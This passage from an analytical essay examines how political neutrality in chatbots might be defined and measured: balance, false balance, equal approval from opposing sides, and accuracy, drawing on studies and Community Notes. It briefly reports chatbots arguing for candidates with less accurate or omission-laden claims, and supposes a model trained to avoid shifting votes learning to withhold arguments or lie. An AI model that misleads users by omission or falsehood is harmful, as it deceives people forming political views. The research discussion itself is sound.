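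The comparison with parties has a similar weakness. The researchers coded each party's position as −2, −1, 1 or 2, with no zero. A model that scored 0 on every issue would therefore come out closest to the party with the mildest positions, regardless of what those positions were. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but the margins were not statistically significant.

Both test results could be accurate. The model behind ChatGPT may well lean left when it has room for only one argument about American politics, and still write balanced text when a Swede asks for an analysis. The longer answers are closer to ordinary use, so they are better evidence of what most users read. But a language model labelled the Swedish texts, and the researchers had not finished checking its labels against human ones.

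### Which questions have sides

One of the Post's questions was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. Gemini argued both sides, and no other model argued for conquest. Under the Post's scoring, Gemini's answer is the balanced one. Many people would say that the question has no second side worth presenting, or at least that giving only one side does not show a political lean.

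The critic who reran the test dropped such questions and kept only those on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the answer the Post called left-leaning and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the one it called right-leaning. Without the Post's instructions, GPT-5.5 then gave only left-leaning arguments in about 16% of its answers, compared with 34% before.

Philosophers of education have debated a similar choice, because teachers have to decide which questions to present as open. On the behavioural criterion, such as the critic's 30% rule, a question is controversial if enough people disagree about it. In *Controversial Issues and the Curriculum* (1981), Robert Dearden objected that this would make even the shape of the earth controversial if enough people denied that it was round, however bad their reasons. He proposed an epistemic criterion instead, on which a question is controversial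 if people can hold opposing views about it without going against reason.

Michael Hand defends Dearden's criterion in *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008) by arguing that schools should above all teach pupils to believe things for good reasons. Teachers hide how strong the reasons are when they present a settled question as open, and if they present an open question as settled, they lead pupils to believe something the reasons don't establish.

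The main difficulty is that someone has to decide what goes against reason, and people disagree about that too. Hand has argued, for example, that schools should teach as settled that homosexuality is not morally wrong, because he thinks the arguments against it fail. Many religious parents would reply that he has settled a question they wanted the school to leave open. The behavioural criterion avoids such disputes because anyone can check it with a poll. The education researcher Diana Hess also points out that questions can tip from open to settled. Whether women should vote was an open question in American politics in 1910 but is now settled.

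The two criteria classify most questions people ask chatbots the same way. Both count abortion as controversial and the boiling point of water as uncontroversial. They differ when many people reject something the evidence has established, such as that the measles vaccine does not cause autism. They also differ when nearly everyone in a country accepts something open to reasonable doubt, perhaps because nobody there has heard the case against it. A model that follows the behavioural criterion would present the vaccine question as open and the national consensus as settled.

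A developer can often avoid choosing between a direct answer and a range of views by dividing the question. "What should we do about climate change?" includes both what causes warming and how much people should pay now to protect later generations. A model can answer the first part directly and present several views on the second. Stray and colleagues made a similar division when choosing issues for their study, including "do you favor carbon taxes?" but excluding whether the climate is changing.

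### False balance

False balance means presenting positions as more equally supported by evidence than they are. The standard example comes from *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's analysis of 636 articles about global warming published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to the warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explained it. Another 35% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution, and about 6% presented only the human contribution. The remaining 6% or so mostly cast doubt on the human contribution.

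Boykoff and Boykoff blamed the journalistic norm of quoting both sides of a dispute. A reporter who lacks the time or expertise to judge the science can quote a scientist from each side and feel safe. But if 95 out of 100 scientists accept a finding and 5 reject it, an article that splits its space equally between the two sides gives each doubter 19 times as much room as each scientist who accepts the finding. Readers who don't know the numbers may conclude that scientists are evenly divided.

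How misleading the articles were depends on when they appeared. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the research for governments, thought it would probably take a decade or more to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally. By 2001 it judged that greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the previous fifty years' warming. An article that treated the cause as uncertain was much closer to the evidence in 1989 than in 2002. A language model learns from articles of both dates, and if it expressed each view as often as they do, it could present a dispute as ongoing long after the evidence had settled it.

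False balance concerns evidence, but Gemini's case for conquest addresses a largely moral question, whether a country may seize land for its resources. Someone who objects to Gemini's answer has to argue that conquest falls outside the range of reasonable moral views, and counting studies cannot show that.

### Manufactured doubt and hidden dissent

Some organisations have exploited journalists' wish for balance. In January 1954, after experiments had linked cigarette tar to cancer in mice, American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. In it, they said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promised to pay for research. In a 1969 memo, the company Brown & Williamson described the strategy with the words "Doubt is our product". In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how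 the industry pressed editors to give its side equal treatment.

The tobacco industry only needed to keep the question of smoking's harms open, and a rule of equal space helped it do that. Surveying public opinion would have been little protection, because many smokers believed the companies. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' method could have found a group of doubters and marked down any answer that failed to represent them. The developer could instead list the reasonable views by hand, as *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* suggests, but would then have to decide whether the industry's scientists were expressing real dissent or just doing their jobs.

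Institutions can also hide a real dispute. In August 1948 the Soviet Union's academy of agricultural sciences, with Stalin's support, condemned genetics and endorsed the theories of its president, Trofim Lysenko, who believed plants could pass on characteristics they had acquired from their surroundings. Geneticists lost their jobs, and journals stopped publishing their work. A model trained on Soviet biology from the following years could have given equal space to every view in its training data and still left out the correct one.

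A defence against one of these problems can make the other worse. Suppose a developer tells its model to present only views supported by a country's leading scientific bodies. This rule would have excluded the tobacco companies' doubts about the harms of smoking in the United States by the late 1960s, but it would also have excluded genetics in the Soviet Union in 1950. Including every published view would restore genetics, at least through foreign journals, but it would also restore the tobacco companies' doubts.

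To tell the two cases apart, the developer has to know how the agreement or disagreement came about. American doctors who denied that smoking was harmful could publish and keep their jobs, but most doctors came to reject their view, whereas Soviet geneticists could not publish. Agreement therefore deserves more trust where critics are free to speak, as Longino's conditions imply, and disagreement deserves less trust where one side's income depends on it. The four measures of balance leave out this information because they all start from views that somebody has already expressed or listed.

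### Protection from the balancer's mistakes

The best argument for balance despite these problems is that developers are fallible. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people assume they cannot be wrong when they silence an opinion because they are sure it is false. He also thought that people who know only their own side of a question don't fully understand even that side, and should hear the opposing arguments from those who believe them.

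In February 2021, Facebook began removing posts that claimed the virus behind Covid-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, as US intelligence agencies began a new inquiry into the virus's origin. Facebook could conclude that the removals had been wrong even if it did not believe the claim.

A rough calculation shows when balance is the better policy. Suppose a developer's staff think they know the right answer to 100 disputed questions, and they are right about 90. If the model gives only their answers, users hear only the wrong view on 10 questions. If it gives both sides equally, users hear the right view on all 100 questions, but always next to a wrong view treated as its equal. Balance is then better if hearing only the wrong view does more than ten times as much harm as hearing both views treated as equals. If the staff were right about 99 questions, hearing only the wrong view would have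 to do more than 100 times as much harm for balance to be better.

Balance makes more sense for questions on which the developer's judgement is unreliable, such as those about recent events or distant countries. The case for balance is stronger for a popular chatbot, which can repeat one mistake in millions of conversations.

Balancing viewpoints offers only partial protection, because whoever does the balancing still chooses which sides to include. It works best for mirrored requests, where users choose the sides themselves. A developer that had never heard of a position could still treat its supporters fairly if the model knew enough to help them as well as it helps everyone else.

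A model can also present a minority view along with how much evidence supports it, for example by stating that most studies found few job losses after a rise in the minimum wage and a smaller number found many. Readers then learn about the minority view without thinking that half of the evidence supports it. But getting the proportions right again depends on the developer's own judgement of the evidence, which balance was supposed to make less important.

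## Approval from opposing sides as the target

Developers can rely less on their own judgement of what is balanced by asking people on opposing sides whether they approve of an answer. If supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage both approve of an answer, neither group can easily complain that it favours the other. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposed a standard based on this idea, called maximum equal approval.

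Stray modelled this target on Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view. Under that policy, editors should write text that all the main parties to a dispute would agree presents their own views accurately, even if they still disagree with each other.

### The definition

Stray and colleagues later expressed the standard mathematically. Let *x* be the user's request and *y* a possible answer. The scores *s*₁(*x*, *y*) and *s*₂(*x*, *y*) measure, from 0 to 1, how much each of the two sides approves of the answer.

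The developer first discards every answer that some other answer beats, meaning that one side likes the other answer more and the other side likes it at least as much. The answers that remain are the Pareto frontier, *P*(*x*). On the frontier, nobody can please one side more without pleasing the other side less. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest imbalance:

*y*\* = arg min *f*(*s*₁(*x*, *y*), *s*₂(*x*, *y*)), for *y* in *P*(*x*).

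Here "arg min" means the answer that makes *f* smallest, where *f* measures inequality, for example as the difference |*s*₁ − *s*₂|.

Suppose a user asks whether to raise the minimum wage, and a developer surveys both sides about four possible answers.

| Answer | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues mostly for the rise | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Puts both cases | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
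| Argues mostly against the rise | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Refuses to answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

The refusal has the smallest difference in approval between the two sides, but it is not on the frontier because both sides prefer every other answer to it. It is therefore not neutral on this definition, although a refusal can be neutral in aim and treatment. Of the three answers on the frontier, the one that presents both sides' cases has by far the smallest difference, so it is the neutral one. Without the frontier requirement, a developer could achieve perfect equality by giving answers that both sides dislike equally.

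If a developer could vary answers smoothly, any sensible measure of inequality would select the same answer, the one where the frontier crosses the line *s*₁ = *s*₂. With only a few answers to choose from, the choice of measure can change the result. Suppose one answer scores (0.80, 0.60) and another scores (0.59, 0.61). The difference rule selects the second, which lowers one side's score by 0.21 and raises the other's by 0.01. A rule that maximizes the lower of the two scores would select the first. Stray and colleagues tried both measures, and a third based on ratios, and got similar results from their data.

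Even the highest approval rate that both sides share may be low. People with strong opinions tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. For example, Stray guesses that the winning answer to whether the war in Gaza was a genocide might get only 20% approval from each side.

### What neutrality is for

Stray and colleagues argue that approval from both sides makes an answer neutral because the purpose of neutrality is to keep both sides' trust, an idea they take from conflict mediation. They would rather have one source that everybody trusts than several that are each trusted only by one faction. They think some widely used chatbots should be neutral, but that not every chatbot has to be.

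Maximum equal approval allows a chatbot's answer to change many people's minds, as long as both sides approve of the answer. An answer can therefore be neutral by this standard without having neutrality of effect. Stray considers the alternative of training a model to have no effect on how people vote, by measuring shifts in their voting intentions and penalising the model for them. Such a model would learn to withhold good arguments, and perhaps to lie, because any new fact might change somebody's vote.

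In the survey by Stray and colleagues, people who approved of an answer were also more likely to trust the model and to want to use it again. But they reported all of this at once, after reading one answer, so the correlation does not show that a chatbot would keep their trust over months of use.

### Twenty American issues

For this survey, the researchers chose 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers. They took ten questions on each from Reddit, ranging from neutral to strongly charged in either direction, and lightly edited them into 200 prompts. Five models gave their default answers: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer that condensed the two into paragraphs of equal length. This produced eight answers per prompt, or 1,600 in total, each with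 a target length of at most 150 words.

Each of the 7,434 participants gave their position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated their agreement with seven statements about each answer, including "I approve of this AI response", from strongly disagree (0) to strongly agree (1). The 208,152 ratings form a public dataset called PARETO. The table gives average approval from the more conservative and the more liberal side of each issue.

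| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The two sides' approval of the balanced answers differed by less than 5% on average. Each side rated these answers 0.06 lower than answers arguing its own case, a drop of about 8%. The drop varied a lot between issues and reached 26% for the conservative side on abortion. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". Approval was also fairly mild, since a rating of "agree" counts as 0.75 and "neither agree nor disagree" as 0.5.

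For every model except Grok, the liberal side liked the default answers more than the conservative side did. The two sides approved of Grok's default answers about as evenly as they did the balanced ones, but Grok's defaults were on the frontier for only one issue in 20, because some other answer usually pleased both sides more. Grok's leans on individual issues also cancel out in its average. For example, the liberal side preferred its answers on abortion, and the conservative side preferred its answers on deportation.

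The balanced answers had the smallest difference on the frontier for 12 of the 20 issues. These results for single issues are much less certain than the averages. Each answer had only about 19 of the 29,736 readings, so the researchers pooled the ten prompts on each issue. That gives about 186 readings for each kind of answer on each issue, or 93 a side if the sides were equal in size. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between the sides on one issue would have a margin of error of about 0.09. Averaging over all 20 issues reduces this to about 0.02, so the liberal lean of GPT's default answers is well established, but which kind of answer had the smallest difference on any one issue may be partly due to chance.

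### Asking which party an answer favours

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured slant more directly, by asking more than 10,000 Americans whether models' answers favoured Democrats or Republicans. They tested 24 models on 30 political questions, according to Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025). On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. Respondents perceived the most slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, respondents thought the answers were less biased and better.

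Models from xAI, which makes Grok, ranked second for left-leaning slant. *AI's Political Architecture* (Hall, 2025) reports that Grok ranked first when the researchers repeated the study with models released by late summer 2025. Stray and colleagues found almost no average lean in Grok, but they tested a later version on different questions, so the two results needn't conflict.

A low slant score is easier to achieve than maximum equal approval. For example, the refusal at (0.30, 0.30) favours neither party, so it could count as perfectly unslanted. Asking about parties also assumes that every dispute follows party lines. Most participants in the PARETO study took the liberal side on some of their four issues and the conservative side on others, and opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the usual left-right division.

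The studies seem to disagree about what people want. Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers higher in quality than slanted ones, even when the slant was towards their own party. In the PARETO study, however, people most approved of answers that argued their own side's case. The results may differ because people often fail to notice a slant they agree with. A Democrat may rate an answer that suits their views as both excellent and unslanted, which would make unslanted answers look more popular than they are. Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding in advance which answers would be one-sided.

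### A popular falsehood

Both studies measure what readers think of an answer, and readers can be wrong. Suppose a country is debating whether to keep its fuel tax, and most opponents wrongly believe that the money pays for politicians' pensions, when it pays for roads. An answer that corrects the mistake gets 0.80 from supporters and 0.30 from opponents. An answer that never mentions where the money goes gets 0.60 from supporters, who notice the omission, and 0.58 from opponents.

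Neither answer beats the other for both sides, so both are on the frontier. The difference in approval between the sides is 0.50 for the first answer and 0.02 for silence, so the rule picks silence. Changing the measure of inequality would not help, because silence also has the higher minimum and the higher total, 1.18 against 1.10.

Stray and colleagues accept that approval is not the same as truth, but they expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which should make the winning answer more accurate. In the fuel tax example, this would require a better answer than the two above, perhaps one that politely corrects the mistake and then gives the best real arguments against the tax. If that answer scored (0.70, 0.62), both sides would prefer it to silence, and the rule would choose it. If it scored (0.72, 0.50), silence would still win, because opponents would approve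 of the answer less than they approve of silence. So the rule favours the truth over silence only if the truth can be told while losing little or no approval from the people who are mistaken.

On the social media platform X, volunteers write Community Notes to correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. The software predicts each rating by adding the average rating, the rater's generosity, the note's helpfulness, and the product of the rater's viewpoint and the note's viewpoint. If only one camp likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for most of its good ratings, and its helpfulness score stays low. X therefore mostly publishes notes that people with opposing views find helpful.

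The notes that pass are usually accurate, at least on Covid-19 vaccines. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes on that subject to be accurate. But X publishes only about 9% of all notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that, among misleading posts with an accurate note, 74% never had that note shown to users. The evidence supports Stray and colleagues' hope that statements approved by both sides will tend to be true, but it also suggests that requiring such approval leaves out many true statements.

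A shortage of ratings, as well as disagreement among raters, keeps notes from being published. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that had failed only the test of helpfulness, and found that a third would have passed with more ratings of the same kind. A developer can get enough ratings by paying a survey panel, so it would probably lose fewer true statements than X does.

### Keeping to questions of value

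Stray and colleagues tested their standard only on policy questions that depend on values. The fuel tax example fits because whether to keep a fuel tax is also a policy question, much like their own question about taxing carbon emissions. People judge the answer partly by its claims about the money.

Some of the prompts in the study also have factual answers. One user asks whether ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, can arrest a neighbour who slammed a door while speaking Spanish. The researchers filed this under deportation, a topic on which Americans hold opposing values, but what the law allows ICE to do doesn't depend on whether the reader supports mass deportation. Another user asks how a $15 minimum wage benefits anyone, which is partly a question about its effects.

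Stray and colleagues argue that facts and values are entangled, since people's values affect which sources they believe, and facts about a policy can change their values. They give this as a reason to present several perspectives even when facts are in dispute. It is also a reason to doubt that anyone can apply the standard only to values. Answering the factual part separately would not solve this, because readers rate the answer as a whole, and a correction they dislike can lower that rating.

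An earlier plan for the project, *Politically Neutral AI* (Stray, 2025), would have tested this. It lists telling the truth as the first goal and proposes including factual questions on which there is a strong consensus. The published study left these questions for later. In that study, participants complained of one-sidedness in 49% of the default answers they strongly disliked, and of false claims in only 6%. The answers may have contained few errors, or readers may seldom have recognised them.

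Stray would go quite far to accommodate mistaken views. If a user believes the earth is flat, Stray would have the model include the best arguments for that belief, in the hope that the user finds the arguments for a round earth more convincing. For other users, the model could normally leave out the flat-earth view.

### Where raters get their views

Institutions can influence a model through its raters as well as its training data, because they shape the raters' views too. In Alden, where the government permits only the *Herald*, supporters and opponents of a coastal railway might both give 0.85 to an answer stating that Brome's soldiers fired first. No measure of inequality would reveal a problem, because both sides learned this from the same newspaper.

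Parties can also influence the chatbot without contacting its developer, by changing which answer counts as neutral. Suppose opponents of the fuel tax used to know that it paid for roads, and gave the accurate answer an approval score of 0.75. Then their party's leaders started the story about pensions, and approval fell to 0.30. The tax and the evidence have not changed, but the rule now ranks an answer that avoids the subject above the accurate one.

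Stray and colleagues have no direct reply to this. Their general answer, that people will object to being misled, works less well when people have heard only one account. They could say that neutrality is meant to preserve trust, and that a chatbot will lose the trust of half the country if it contradicts what that half believes. This may be true in the short run, but opponents of the fuel tax who later learned where the money went might also wonder why the chatbot never told them.

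A developer can't survey people about every question, so Stray suggests training a model to predict what each side would approve of. That model would learn about the sides from text that institutions have shaped. Stray acknowledges that biased training data could misrepresent the sides, and that someone could plant text to make a position seem more popular than it is. Predicting approval may also be difficult because, as Hall reports, language models' judgements of slant often differed from those of the American public.

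### Withholding approval

People who know that their ratings decide what a chatbot will tell others have a reason to rate dishonestly. In the minimum wage example, supporters honestly gave 0.80 to the answer mostly for the rise, 0.68 to the one that presented both cases and 0.35 to the one mostly against. Suppose they report 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 instead. The scores become (0.40, 0.40), (0.20, 0.66) and (0.10, 0.82). The answer supporters like best now has a difference of zero between the two sides and is still on the frontier, so it is chosen because supporters reported half their real approval of it.

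If opponents use the same trick, they might report 0.10 for the answer mostly supporting the rise, 0.20 for the one presenting both cases and 0.35 for the one mostly opposing it. The scores are then (0.40, 0.10), (0.20, 0.20) and (0.10, 0.35). The refusal, still at (0.30, 0.30), is now on the frontier with equal scores, so the chatbot refuses to answer.

Simulations suggest that Community Notes is very vulnerable to dishonest ratings. Truong and colleagues ran X's published software on about 1.8 million artificial ratings by 10,750 raters, some of whom, acting independently, marked down every note they thought helpful. When the dishonest raters made up about 12% of all raters, X's filter for unreliable raters stopped catching them, and the software published none of the helpful notes.

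An average over a survey sample is harder to manipulate. If 10% of supporters lowered their rating of the answer that presents both cases from 0.68 to 0, the average among all supporters would fall only to 0.61, and that answer would still win. A developer can also choose raters at random and not tell them how it will use their ratings. Successful manipulation would require a large share of one side to participate, which is unlikely in an academic study but easier to imagine once a party's supporters know that surveys determine what a popular chatbot says. Stray and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

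### People outside the two sides

The study divided people into two sides on each issue and included only U.S. residents. One issue was whether teenagers should be allowed to work longer hours in more kinds of job, but all the raters were adults. People who aren't surveyed can't affect the result, even if a policy affects them most.

As with balance, someone has to decide which positions count as sides. Slachmuijlder (2025), in *The AI changed my mind. Should it?*, worries that people with better access to developers and training data will have more influence over that decision. Stray and colleagues would exclude fringe positions and point out that Wikipedia's editors have to do the same. They would generally include a dangerous idea that enough people hold, because a faction shut out of democratic debate may turn against democracy, but they would exclude incitement to imminent violence.

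They also consider the objection that treating unequal groups equally preserves the inequality. They reply that equal approval helps small groups, since a side with 10% of the population counts as much as one with 90%, and that people often disagree about which side is more powerful. The first point holds when the small group is weak, but on a proposal to tax large fortunes, the smaller side might include most of the country's richest people.

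Stray and colleagues suggest choosing the sides with less discretion by using a statistical method that sorts people into *k* groups by their opinions. In a population of *n*, the method guarantees representation to any group of at least *n*/*k* people who think sufficiently alike. Stray thinks surveys can handle perhaps three to five sides. With five, a group needs 20% of the population to be guaranteed representation, so the ferrymen whom Alden and Brome put out of work would have no guarantee.

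## Accuracy as the target

Once opponents of the fuel tax came to believe that it paid for politicians' pensions, the rule of equal approval favoured an answer that avoided the subject, even though the tax still paid for roads. A developer who aimed for accuracy would have the model say so both before and after the rumour spread, whether or not the raters approved.

The main argument for accuracy as a target is that an accurate answer doesn't depend on where the parties stand, so a party can't get better treatment by becoming more extreme, splitting in two or misleading its supporters. The developer also doesn't need to decide who counts as a side. If there is good evidence that Alden and Brome jailed their ferrymen, the model can report it even though the ferrymen are too few to form a group in any survey. A developer who holds everyone's claims to the same standard of evidence is also neutral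 in treatment, although the answers will usually help some parties more than others.

### One claim

Accuracy means that the claims in an answer are true and that the model's confidence in them matches the evidence. Meteorologists measure both at once with a score that Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If a forecaster gives a claim the probability *p*, the penalty is (1 − *p*)² when the claim turns out true and *p*² when it turns out false. Suppose that a fraction *r* of claims like this one are true. The average penalty is then

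*r*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *r*)*p*².

Suppose a model assigns probability *p* to each of a set of claims, and a fraction *r* of them are true. If the penalty is the average squared error, its derivative with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *r*), so the penalty is smallest when *p* = *r*. For example, a model does best by being 70% confident in claims of which 70% are true.

Pretraining penalizes a model for failing to match how often people write a claim, whether or not the claim is true, so a program can compute the penalty from the text alone. Computing a Brier score, which compares stated probabilities with outcomes, requires first finding out which claims were true.

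### When every sentence is true

In February 2021 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of bills for the US Congress, projected that raising the federal minimum wage to $15 by 2025 would cut employment by 1.4 million and lift 900,000 people out of poverty. A chatbot that mentioned only the lost jobs or only the fall in poverty would report the CBO's work correctly but give readers a poor idea of what the CBO expected.

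Selection can even reverse a conclusion. Suppose there are ten independent studies of whether a wage rise reduced employment. Seven each favour the view that it did, by 2 to 1, and three each favour the opposite view, by 2 to 1. Someone who starts from even odds and reads all ten should end up at 2⁷ / 2³ = 16 to 1 that the rise reduced employment, a probability of 94%. Someone who starts from the same odds but reads only accurate summaries of the three, and doesn't suspect that there are other studies, will end up at 1 to 8, or 11%.

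David Rand, who studies political persuasion, makes the same point in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), warning that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". So the accuracy of a whole answer also depends on what readers will conclude from it. An answer is accurate in this sense if believing it would make someone about as confident in each conclusion as the full evidence warrants. This is much harder to measure than the share of true sentences, because researchers would need to know both the full evidence and what readers infer.

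### Correcting one side more often

Suppose supporters and opponents of a policy each make 100 factual claims, and 10 of the supporters' claims and 30 of the opponents' are false. A model that corrects every false claim will correct opponents three times as often. To correct both sides equally, it would have to ignore 20 of the opponents' mistakes or invent 20 for the supporters. Equal numbers of corrections would therefore indicate inaccuracy here, although someone who only counted them might think the model was fair.

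Fisher and colleagues list reasons to doubt that neutrality is desirable. One is that pursuing neutrality may mean including worse information if the quality of information differs between political viewpoints. This argument applies more to balance than to neutral treatment, since a developer can apply one standard of evidence to everyone. Whether accuracy and balance conflict in practice depends on how evenly people's and models' mistakes are spread across political viewpoints.

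### Who shares unreliable news

*Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang et al., 2024) studied 9,000 people who used Twitter during the 2020 US election. Half had shared the hashtag #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. The Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites, so the difference in suspensions may not reflect political bias.

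Judgments about which sites are low-quality may be biased, since the journalists and academics who make them may lean left. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) uses two sets of ratings for 60 news sites, one from eight professional fact-checkers and one from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. The fourfold difference appeared with both sets. The Trump group still shared far more low-quality news by Republicans' ratings alone.

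The team found a similar pattern in seven other sets of data, covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023. But the politically active Twitter users in the study were not typical Americans, and people can share a true story from an unreliable site. The study does not establish whether Twitter was fair. It shows that a company with fair rules could have suspended the two groups at very different rates, so the rates alone are not evidence of bias.

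Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, looked at individual posts instead of whole sites. They used X's Community Notes, which need approval from raters with opposing views. Of 218,382 English-language notes that volunteers proposed between January 2023 and June 2024, 60.05% were about Republicans' posts. Raters then approved 10.41% of the notes on Republicans' posts and 6.78% of those on Democrats' posts. Together these give

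(60.05 / 39.95) × (10.41 / 6.78) ≈ 2.3

approved notes about Republicans for every one about a Democrat.

The 60% figure could mean that more Democrats write notes. The difference in approval is harder to explain that way, because a note that only Democrats like should not be approved. Republicans did not post more either, since a random sample contained more posts by Democrats. The exact ratio is less certain. Renault and colleagues inferred each person's party mostly from the accounts that person followed. When the researchers used only one of their two methods, the ratio fell to 1.7 or 2.1, depending on which one they used.

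### Models arguing for candidates

A model might make more mistakes on one side than the other even if it never repeats anyone's posts. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots try to win voters over to a candidate. A different model with web access then scored each message's accuracy from 0 to 100. In the United States, messages supporting Donald Trump scored about 22.5 points lower than messages supporting Kamala Harris.

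| Contest | Less accurate side | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential election, 2024 | Trump | 22.5 |
| Polish presidential election, 2025 | Nawrocki (right) | 6.3 |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | Poilievre (right) | 4.7 |
| Massachusetts vote on legalising psychedelics, 2024 | Neither | 1.0, within chance |

In Canada, the gap grew from about 2 points to 7 when the researchers told the chatbot to avoid using facts and evidence. They also had twelve other models, all now outdated, write the opening reply to a sample of the American participants. All twelve were less accurate when arguing for Trump, by an average of 49 points.

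Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), suggest that persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in what models "know", even when the models are instructed to be truthful. This could explain why the case for Trump was less accurate without assuming that there were fewer true things to say for him. The change in accuracy over the conversation fits this explanation. In Lin and colleagues' fitted trend, the gap shrank from about 35 points in a chatbot's first message to about 9 in its fourth, mostly because the case for Trump became more accurate. So the chatbot could apparently produce accurate arguments for Trump but didn't start with them, though it may also have made safer and vaguer claims as the conversation went on.

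These scores mainly measure the accuracy of individual claims. One pro-Trump message, about a proposal to tax unrealised capital gains, scored 95 even though the scoring model flagged its presentation of the proposal as biased. One pro-Harris message scored 100 while praising her integrity, which can't be fact-checked. If the chatbots arguing for either candidate misled voters by leaving things out, most of that would not show in the table.

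### Training for truth

Some researchers have suspected that training a model to be truthful makes it lean left. The idea owes much to *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024), which used small models that are now dated. The team trained reward models, which score text so that developers can train chatbots on the scores, to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three sizes of model and four sets of statements, including school science and facts from Wikipedia. Each reward model then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, with one statement from the left and one from the right in each pair.

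In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The researchers had removed the few political items from the training statements, so the models had not simply learned those. Wording explained the result for at most one of the four sets. The lean was strong on labour unions but reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

A preference for truth can't fully explain this, because many of the political statements express values, and the answers to science questions don't establish whether the state should execute murderers. The reward models had probably learned to associate sounding true with sounding left-wing, perhaps from pretraining. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that they may have taught the models quirks of the datasets instead of truth. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) went further and argued that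 a model with the aims developers usually set would have to lean left.

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) later tested 20 models on questions with published answers. The models had to predict the direction of the effect in each of 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals, such as whether a policy raised or lowered employment. In 878 cases, supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results, and the published finding matched one of these expectations. It matched the interventionists' expectation in 507 cases and the free-market supporters' in 371.

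Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate when the interventionists were right. Proprietary models averaged 72.5% on those questions and 64.1% on the others. The gap was about 20 points in healthcare and 1 point in trade. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were slightly more accurate when the free-marketeers were right, so a left-leaning pattern of errors is not inevitable, at least on this kind of question.

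The accuracy gap exaggerates the slant, though. Suppose a model guessed at random, choosing the interventionist result 57.7% of the time to match its share of the findings. It would be right on 57.7% of the interventionist findings and 42.3% of the free-market ones, a gap of 15 points, but its errors would split evenly, with about 214 in each direction. The direction of errors is therefore a better measure of slant, and by that measure the proprietary models were close to even. Their errors favouring intervention outnumbered those favouring markets by about 2 per 100 errors, compared with about 7 per 100 for open models.

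Lee and colleagues also had to treat each published finding as correct. If journals were more willing to publish results that favour intervention, a model could score well by having the same bias.

### Do the judges lean too?

Any finding that one side makes more errors depends on somebody's judgement of what an error is. Reason, a libertarian magazine, raised this objection when it covered the Twitter study, since people disagree about what counts as misinformation. Balanced panels and Community Notes partly address the objection. Lin and colleagues used a language model as their judge, so they needed a separate check.

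They had a model from the same company rate 207 articles that three professional fact-checkers had already rated. Its ratings correlated at 0.69 with those of the individual fact-checkers, whose ratings correlated at 0.62 with one another. They also showed 80 of the judge's verdicts on the chatbots' messages to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, who on average agreed with each verdict.

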